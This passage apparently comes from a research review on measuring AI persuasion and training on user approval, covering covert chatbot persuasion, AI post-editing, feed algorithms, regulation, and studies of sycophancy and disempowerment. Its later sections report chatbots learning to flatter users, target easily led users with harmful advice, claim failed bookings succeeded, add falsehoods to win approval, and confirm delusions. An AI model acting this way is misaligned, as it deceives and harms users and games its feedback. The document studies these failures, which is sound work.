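| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote almost 300 words per message in under a second, while debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

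The AI also affected what people did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

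Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Fact-checkers can still provide outcome feedback on belief accuracy by looking up the claims, but developers can't rely on users to report the errors.

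### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

Both sets of experiments paid people to discuss a topic that the researchers had chosen. Most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using their own chatbot, which 3,160 American registered voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks of normal use, some participants spent eight weeks with a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

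The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, while the hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

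One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the participants assigned to it never saw the subject come up. But this explains only part of the result. Even among people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose usual topics gave the chatbot more chances did not change their minds more. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

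This is reassuring about secret instructions to promote a single policy. It is less informative about norms that an AI can affect in almost every conversation. For example, a chatbot that always tells users what to do, instead of setting out their options, could influence their idea of good advice every time they ask for it. A trial of that influence would probably have to last years, and by then the new norm could have spread to the control group too.

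Users of the persuasive chatbot rated it about 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than users of the normal chatbot rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues think this could deter companies from covert persuasion. However, users' trust in the chatbot and the number of messages they sent did not detectably change. A company would see the small fall in ratings only if it compared its chatbot with one that wasn't persuading anyone, and a company that was steering its users on purpose would have no reason to publish the comparison. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could instead send a chatbot the same questions every month and check whether its answers become more political.

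### Decisions that changed while ratings did not

In another experiment, ratings showed no sign of a problem. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The researchers chose real companies that people could reasonably rank in any order, and hid their names. Participants then discussed their ranking with an AI and ranked the companies again.

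The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers assigned in rotation. It used the same facts about the companies for everyone, but for half the participants it also connected its arguments to their values and circumstances, such as their age, job, income and household. For example, it might tell a nurse who lived alone that a company with many medicines on sale would suit someone who couldn't afford a sudden loss.

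| Measure | Without personal arguments | With personal arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Quality of the AI's responses (1–7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| How right its ranking was (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Willingness to use it again (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.29 |
| How much it influenced them (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

People who heard the personal arguments also moved further towards the AI's ranking. The two groups did not differ detectably on any of the seven measures of what they thought of the AI, including trust, intelligence and likeability, though a small fall in likeability remains possible. A company that compared the two versions by user ratings would probably have concluded that they were equally good, and missed that one of them led 24 more people in every 100 to change their decision.

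Participants did report feeling more influenced, so developers could learn something by asking people about influence directly. But they couldn't tell from the answers whether the influence was good, since people may also feel strongly influenced by an excellent teacher. Noticing the influence also didn't seem to protect people from it. Participants whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved the most towards the AI's ranking, even though they were less likely to think it was right.

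In Sturgeon's test, the AI would have argued for any of the six rankings, and its personal arguments were equally successful whatever the user's first ranking was. People coming round to its view is therefore no evidence that its ranking was the best one. The companies' share prices over the coming years will eventually provide some feedback on the rankings, but there would be no comparable measure if the AI had ranked ways to raise a child.

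We should be careful about generalising from 240 people who had one short conversation and no money at stake. Personalised arguments changed their rankings but did not detectably change how likely they said they were to invest. Such arguments added very little in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, possibly because someone's age and income are less relevant to judging a government policy than to choosing an investment. If so, the personalised arguments may have helped some participants choose better investments, but we can't tell from the experiment which participants the AI helped and which it merely steered.

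### AI that edits what people say to each other

AI can also influence opinion by rewriting posts before other people read them. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, studied this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 disputed topics, asked for drafts or improved versions that kept the original meaning, and used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They did not run an experiment on people.

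The models nevertheless changed the stance of the texts, and models from different companies mostly changed it in the same direction. For example, they made posts more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism. A model's stated opinion did not reliably predict its edits, as the models were positive about atheism when asked directly.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled how such edits might spread through a social network. In each round, people combine their original opinion with the posts they read. Their stubbornness, λ, is the weight they give to their original opinion. The AI moves every post part of the way towards a fixed point, ν, and m is the share of the original opinion that survives the edit. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is evenly balanced, the long-run change in average opinion is the average change from a single edit multiplied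 by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Suppose average support for a policy is 0.40 and the AI moves each post a fifth of the way towards 0.80, so that m is 0.8. This raises the average post by 0.08, to 0.48. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, and average support eventually rises by about 0.13, to 0.53. The average person goes from slightly against the policy to slightly in favour, even though the average post was still slightly against it after the first round of edits. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 accounts, the long-run change was up to 8.9 times the change from a single edit.

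The simulations assume that readers respond to an edited post as they would to the author's real opinion. Experiments with people provide some evidence for parts of this process. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI help, and 11,091 readers judged them without knowing which were which. The AI help distorted readers' impressions of the writers' views. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which biased writing assistants changed both what people wrote and what they later thought. But these findings aren't evidence that the effect grows as it spreads through a real network.

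A company can also create such a bias through its instructions to a model. X has a feature that uses the AI model Grok to explain users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the feature's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok's claims supported the pro-choice posts 35 per cent of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. The researchers traced the difference mainly to an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. When they removed that instruction, they found no significant bias.

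An auditor can check an AI-edited post against the author's first draft, which the AI has not altered, and measure how far the stance moved. This comparison can show that the AI misrepresented the author's opinion, but not whether readers who then changed their minds were better off with their old view.

### Switching off the feed on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The algorithmic feed chooses which posts people see, including posts from accounts they don't follow, while the chronological feed shows the newest posts first.

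Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's political opinions to the right. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. One of the researchers told PsyPost that the effects on political opinions ranged from about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but came after only seven weeks. The researchers found no effect on which party people identified with.

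People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept roughly the same opinions. According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, this is because the algorithm had led them to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the switch. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) specifies that these accounts included conservative activists.

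The two switches involved different people, so the experiment did not test whether the users whose views had moved to the right would have moved back. But it did show that removing an algorithm after long use need not undo its influence. This helps explain why earlier experiments with Meta found that switching to a chronological feed hardly affected political attitudes. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that those studies couldn't show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views.

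We could make the same mistake if we measured an AI's influence by switching it off. Suppose after ten years of AI advice, researchers take the AI away from half its users for two months and find no change in how much those users want to be told what to do. The AI may never have influenced them, or its influence may have lasted. To tell the difference, the researchers would need to compare them with people who had never used it.

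Experiments on individuals can also miss changes in the debate between them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* modelled debate across the whole platform and found that a chronological feed made it less segregated, although the trial had found no effect on how much individual users disliked their opponents.

### Conspiracy theories

In all these experiments, reasonable people could disagree about which way opinion ought to move. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue in both directions, depending on what the user already believed. Trials on conspiracy theories, by contrast, concern factual claims, so we often know which direction is an improvement. If someone believes that the American government faked the moon landings, a conversation that makes them less sure has made their beliefs more accurate.

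Chatbots can be good at changing people's beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that used evidence to argue against it. Rahman and colleagues report that belief fell by about 20 per cent and that the effect lasted two months. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials that found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations, more than the open conversation about basic income achieved.

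This change is an improvement because of the evidence about the moon landings, not because of its size. Hackenburg and colleagues report that other research has found AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. If researchers recorded only how far people's beliefs moved and how satisfied people were, a successful correction and a successful deception could look the same.

Even here, researchers need to choose the right claims to test. A chatbot that made people doubt every alleged conspiracy would do well in a trial that included only false ones. Including real conspiracies, such as the attempt by President Nixon and his staff to cover up the Watergate burglary, would show whether people had become better at telling true claims from false ones or just more trusting of official accounts. How far citizens should trust official accounts is partly a matter of values.

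### Whether AI moves people towards moderate or expert opinion

The success of these trials raises the broader hope that AI will move the public towards moderate or expert opinion. Language models learn from large amounts of expert writing, and companies that want customers from every political party have a reason to avoid extreme answers. A chatbot can also respond patiently to one person's doubts, which few experts have time to do. If social media rewards outrage, AI advice might counteract that effect.

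*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested an AI instructed either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that the AI could make them more confident.

But someone who becomes more moderate can also become less accurate, for example by going from 95 to 80 per cent sure that smoking causes cancer. Which way an AI moves opinions also depends on the model and its instructions. The models in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could move people to the left or the right, and the editing tools that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested pulled posts to one side of a debate rather than towards the middle.

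The hope combines a factual claim with an evaluative one. The factual claim is that talking to an AI can make people's beliefs more accurate, which is plausible where experts have a good record. Suppose economists estimate that a higher minimum wage would raise the pay of a million workers and eliminate 20,000 jobs. Some voters think it would eliminate no jobs, and others think half a million. If talking to an AI brings both groups closer to 20,000, researchers can measure the change, and later employment figures may show whether the economists were right.

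How AI affects what voters know also depends on what it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much political campaigning is selective or misleading, so even an AI that makes mistakes could leave voters better informed than they would otherwise have been. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

The evaluative claim is that it would be good for people to have more moderate or expert-like values. A voter who knows that the policy would eliminate 20,000 jobs still has to decide whether higher pay for a million people is worth that loss. Economists have no special authority on that question, and they may differ from the public in how much they care about efficiency compared with fairness. A test of people's knowledge will show an improvement whether an AI passes on only the experts' facts or their values as well.

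Moderation is no better as a standard of merit, because the middle of a debate depends on who takes part. Condorcet proposed freeing most enslaved people only gradually, a position between those who wanted to keep slavery and those who wanted to end it at once. Few people today think that position was right. A trial in his time could have measured whether an adviser moved people towards that position, but not whether they should have gone further.

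### Legal and company tests for manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

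Randomised trials can provide some of this evidence. They are the best way to find out whether people would have decided differently without the technique, since the control group isn't exposed to it. They can also help show harm if the decision is about health or money. If a chatbot used deception to sell people a bad investment, a court could look at what they lost.

Harm is much harder to prove when only an opinion has changed. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot that argued covertly about basic income, and a company that did the same might well be using a manipulative technique. But a regulator who called support for basic income a harm would be taking a political side. The regulator could object to the secrecy instead, but the ban requires significant harm as well. The effect on each person may also be tiny even if the total is large. If one in a hundred voters changed sides in a country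 with 50 million voters, 500,000 votes would change, but none of those voters could easily show that the change had hurt them.

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the biases they found in AI editing are legal under EU law. The AI Act treats systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence elections or voting, but a tool for polishing posts has a different purpose. The duty to disclose AI-generated text mainly concerns text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and the researchers doubt that it would usually apply to the platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess negative effects on civic discourse and elections. A platform could measure how far its AI moves opinion, but it would need a view of what good civic discourse is to call the effect negative.

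In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which describes the capabilities that would require extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it would deal with the risk through other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning.

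Researchers can measure parts of DeepMind's threshold. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. A company could repeat such a test before every release.

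The result would depend heavily on how the company ran the test. The same chatbot project produced an effect of 0.36 standard deviations in an arranged conversation and 0.034 in everyday use. In the comparison with human experts, the AI moved opinion by 12.9 points at first but by only 1.9 points months later. A model could therefore count as substantially changing beliefs in one test but not in another, and the company would choose the test.

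A better test would not settle whether the change was harmful. Suppose an AI makes only true claims and persuades a million people that it is foolish to overrule AI advice. A well-designed trial could show how many people changed their minds, how long the change lasted and that the claims were accurate. To apply the threshold, the company would still have to decide whether the new view left people worse off, which the trial would not have measured.

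## User approval as a measure: training experiments and conversation records

Companies can't run a trial on every answer a chatbot gives, so they train it partly on whether people like its answers. Some tasks have a better test. For example, a company can run a program the chatbot writes to see whether it works. But if someone asks whether to forgive a brother, the company has no such test and will probably never learn how things went between the two of them. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds, is free to collect and is easy to count.

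The usual method starts with paid annotators, who compare answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices. They then train the chatbot to give more answers that the preference model scores highly. They can also train on ratings from the chatbot's users, which keep arriving after release and reflect each user's tastes.

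Economists often treat purchases similarly, as evidence that people benefit from what they buy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) points out that this evidence is weaker when an AI satisfies wants that it helped to create. Ratings have the same weakness. Training adds another, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever earns a high rating, including answers that please people without helping them.

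### Training on users who are easily led

In an early experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users and scored each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the models on both, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

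The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most situations, but within a few rounds of further training it learned to do harm. Some simulated users wanted to drink, gamble or steal and rated supportive replies highly, so the chatbot encouraged them. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling medication from her pharmacy was like a temporary loan. In another setting, users asked it to book flights or restaurants, but the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

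Most real users would not reward such advice. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions of the therapy conversations in which only some users were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Hypothetical ratings show why training favours this behaviour.

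| How the chatbot behaves | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone's harmful plans | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

A company that looked only at the average would see a small improvement.

The chatbot could use almost any clue to tell users apart. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to use that preference. When the users' opening messages and descriptions were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

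Standard tests missed most of this behaviour. After training in which 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot did about as well as the original model on public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking tasks the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them, which is harder to notice.

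Asking the chatbot to explain its advice didn't help much either. When Williams and colleagues let it reason privately before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The researchers call this feedback gaming and distinguish it from feedback tampering, in which an AI changes something deeper in people, such as their values. The simulated users mostly kept the same standards, and the chatbot exploited weaknesses in those standards, so an outsider could still see that the advice was bad. In Carroll's earlier example, Bob came to approve of the conspiracy videos because they had changed him. If a whole population were changed in this way, there might be no outsiders to notice.

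The experiment does not show how often real chatbots do this. The researchers chose situations where harmful replies would earn approval, and they used no real users because testing such advice on people would be costly and possibly unethical. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where theory predicts stronger incentives to change people, but the training was too unstable to test the prediction. The targeting result is still worrying because it needs only a small minority of users who reward bad advice, which a large chatbot service probably has.

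### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for approval. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the version most of these people preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what they thought of each version.

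The table gives the results for text feedback. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50 per cent of choices. Another AI, GPT-4o, checked each message against its source for false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
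| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the models gained approval and became less accurate, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, a model raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. The exception was Llama on social media, which became both more popular and more accurate, so gaining approval doesn't always reduce accuracy.

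Some of the increases are based on few messages. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, and Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13. The rise in its false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much stronger evidence. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, training still made sales pitches more misleading on average, but it did not increase disinformation in election messages.

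El and Zou also tested the sales result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, very close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. The researchers suggest that real audiences might make models more honest, because people can use what they already know to punish false claims. That would work for obvious falsehoods, but participants in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were very bad at noticing inaccurate claims.

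Training also made the campaign messages more populist. With text feedback, the share that GPT-4o classified as populist rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama. For example, a candidate described before training as a "defender of our Constitution" was described afterwards as opposing an assault on it by "the radical progressive left". El and Zou count this as a harm because such messages oversimplify issues and divide people, though they grant that populism can express real public feeling. This harm is harder to check than a death toll, which can be compared with the news article, because whether a campaign should be more populist is a political question. Hearing many such messages may also change how voters answer it.

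### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's tests before the update's release did not detect the problem. Human testers had instructions about tone and style, but none about sycophancy. Some of them said the model seemed slightly "off". But in A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results, users rated the new version well, and this persuaded OpenAI to release it.

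OpenAI traced the behaviour to too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the effect of its other training signals. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had concentrated on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Users' complaints exposed the problem, so their judgment worked as a check even though their ratings had not. One likely reason the ratings failed is that each covers a single answer, where a little praise is pleasant. Excessive praise is easier to notice after a chatbot has called twenty ordinary ideas brilliant. Users could also compare the update with the version they had used a few days earlier. If OpenAI had introduced the same change gradually over three years, fewer users would have clearly remembered the earlier behavior, and new users would never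 have seen it.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. Engineers can detect an outage without asking anyone's opinion, but a chatbot with a bad personality keeps working, so someone has to recognise that its answers have got worse.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Complaints can reveal a problem but not how common it is. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their two co-authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers worked mainly with summaries of groups of conversations.

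The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into thinking that economic needs should come first although they care more about the forest, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

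This definition covers whether beliefs are accurate but not whether values are good. Sharma and colleagues ask whether a judgment is true to the person's own values, meaning lasting principles rather than passing wishes. They think people have to discover these for themselves. But an AI might change the principles too. If ten years of advice made someone care less about forests and more about jobs, their support for the project would reflect their new values, and the definition would count it as authentic.

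A single conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, which is the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. For example, an AI that confirms a delusion creates a severe risk of false belief. A user who says they trust only the AI's ethical guidance faces a severe risk to their value judgments.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe risks to value judgments and to actions each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those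 about software.

In these conversations, Claude agreed too readily with users' existing beliefs more often than it made things up, which it rarely did. For instance, it treated ordinary technical faults as proof of a plot against the user. In conversations about values, users asked whether they or someone else had done wrong, and Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users rarely objected. When they delegated actions, Claude often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and many users seemed to send them unchanged.

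### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of risk, and the patterns were similar across topics.

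They then tested whether Anthropic's training would encourage this behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They used a standard preference model to select the highest-scoring answers, which were about as likely to be disempowering as Claude's answers in general. The preference model therefore did not favour disempowering answers, although users apparently liked them, and it did little to discourage them. Another AI judged which answers were disempowering, and it sometimes classified very similar answers differently.

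The user ratings are limited evidence. Each one applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. If Claude confirmed a suspicion as the user wanted and also gave good legal advice, a high rating could reflect either or both. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may differ from the rest. The results are consistent with Rahman and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's ratings can stay the same when its influence increases, but only an experiment could show that the risky replies themselves caused the higher ratings.

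The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

### Who expressed regret

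In some conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually been disempowered. They call this actualised disempowerment.

| What Claude affected | Share of the 1.5 million conversations | What could count as a sign | How users usually reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about facts | 0.048% | The user adopted a false belief or acted on it | Most went on believing |
| Actions | 0.018% | The user regretted an action or felt it was not their own | Many regretted it at once |
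| Value judgments | None found | The user regretted or resented a judgment they had accepted | No cases to examine |

One summary describes about 50 users who sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or family members. Many soon regretted it. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In some cases, the message had led to a quarrel or the recipient had blocked the user.

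Another summary describes about 50 users who had adopted false beliefs about things like conspiracies, secret surveillance or the hidden feelings of a romantic interest. Some ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble as a result. Most still held the belief, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. In the separate sample of rated conversations, those in which users had adopted false beliefs also received more thumbs-up than average.

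The contrast makes sense, because someone who sends a bad message may get an angry reply within minutes, while someone who believes in a plot can treat every setback as further proof. But part of the contrast comes from the method. The classifier could count a false belief whether or not the user regretted it, but it identified distorted actions largely by the user's regret, so it would miss someone who sent an unsuitable message and never thought about it again. It also assessed the plausibility of beliefs from the conversation alone, without checking the facts, and a few of the users who thought someone was following them may have been right.

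The method could hardly have found a case involving value judgments. Suppose Claude tells a woman that her husband is selfish and that she deserves better, and she leaves him. To appear in the figures, she would have to return to the same conversation and say that she had been wrong to listen. She might regret it two years later and tell a friend instead. Or Claude might have changed her idea of what a wife can expect, in which case she would not regret leaving. Sharma and colleagues say that finding no cases does not show that there were none, and compare the problem to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

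The researchers do report some cases of distorted value judgments in the separate sample of rated conversations, and these received far fewer thumbs-up than average. This doesn't show that users dislike having their values distorted, because the signs of distortion the researchers looked for often included regret, and people who regret taking advice tend to rate it badly.

All these figures are rough for other reasons too. The study covers only Claude, and other chatbots have different users and habits. The researchers could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. They report that the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. But the scale has only four levels, so a classifier could meet this standard and still often rate mild cases as moderate.

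### The wish to defer

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may instead reflect a strong wish to defer. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may know exactly what they are giving up and be glad to do so. Many people are happy to let a doctor, a priest or an older sister tell them what to do. The researchers accept this and say deference is harmful only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that don't fit the person's values. On this reading, the ratings correctly record what users want, and an AI that kept asking them to examine their values would be annoying and perhaps condescending.

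An experiment could help to decide between the two readings. Suppose a company randomly splits 2,000 users who ask about personal problems into two equal groups. It gives the first group direct instructions and asks the second group questions that help them decide. That day, 80 per cent of the first group and 65 per cent of the second give a thumbs-up. Three months later, the company asks everyone whether they are glad they got that kind of help. If 50 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second say yes, the early ratings were a poor guide to what people wanted on reflection. If the first group is still happier, it is more likely that users really want to defer.

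The second result could also occur because three months of instructions taught people to like them. The company could check by asking both groups, before and after, how much they want an adviser to decide for them. If that desire grew only in the group that received instructions, the AI probably caused it. The company would then have to decide whether to go by what people wanted before or after, which collecting more ratings would not settle.

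### Rewarding outcomes instead of approval

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose making competence, rather than approval, the main target of AI training, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Developers would judge competence by results, such as whether a business plan produces a working business or medical advice improves health. They would choose the measure before the AI gives its answer, so that nobody could pick a flattering one afterwards.

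Rewarding real outcomes would fix several of the failures in the training experiments. A developer could reward the booking assistant only when a reservation exists in the restaurant's system. A shop could reward its sales AI for products that customers keep, so inventing a silicone case would lower its reward. Outcomes would take longer to arrive than a thumbs-up, and some would be hard to interpret, since a good business plan can fail in a recession. But bad luck should roughly even out over thousands of plans.

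Kazeev and Phan argue that an outcome, unlike a rater, can't be flattered. This is true of a bankruptcy or a death, but less true of many personal outcomes, which researchers learn about by asking people. For example, Kazeev and Phan want to measure whether a relationship has been repaired. If the measure is how satisfied the couple say they are, an AI could raise it by helping them get along or by persuading them to expect less of each other.

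Rewarding outcomes could also teach an AI to lie for people's own good. Patients who are too confident in a treatment may take their pills more reliably, so an AI that exaggerated the benefits could get better results than an honest one. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit that no outcome can justify breaking. They suggest testing honesty by asking the same question in different ways and checking whether the AI's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. These tests would catch an AI that says what it does not believe, though an AI can also mislead people by choosing which true things to mention.

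Someone also has to decide which outcome counts. Kazeev and Phan note that one could judge advice about education by a student's later earnings, independence or contribution to civic life. They would choose the outcome based on the user's goal. This works well if the goal came from the user. But a student who has talked to an AI about careers every week since the age of twelve may have got the goal from the AI too. A high score for helping the student reach that goal would not show whether it was a good goal to acquire.

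Kazeev and Phan would use proxies that correlate with the outcome when nobody can observe it directly. Doctors do this when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. They can trust the measurement because earlier studies followed patients long enough to see who had strokes. No such studies exist for proxies of a norm's merit. Researchers might record how often people overrule an AI, but they couldn't know whether a high number is a good sign unless they already had some way to tell which societies had the better norm.

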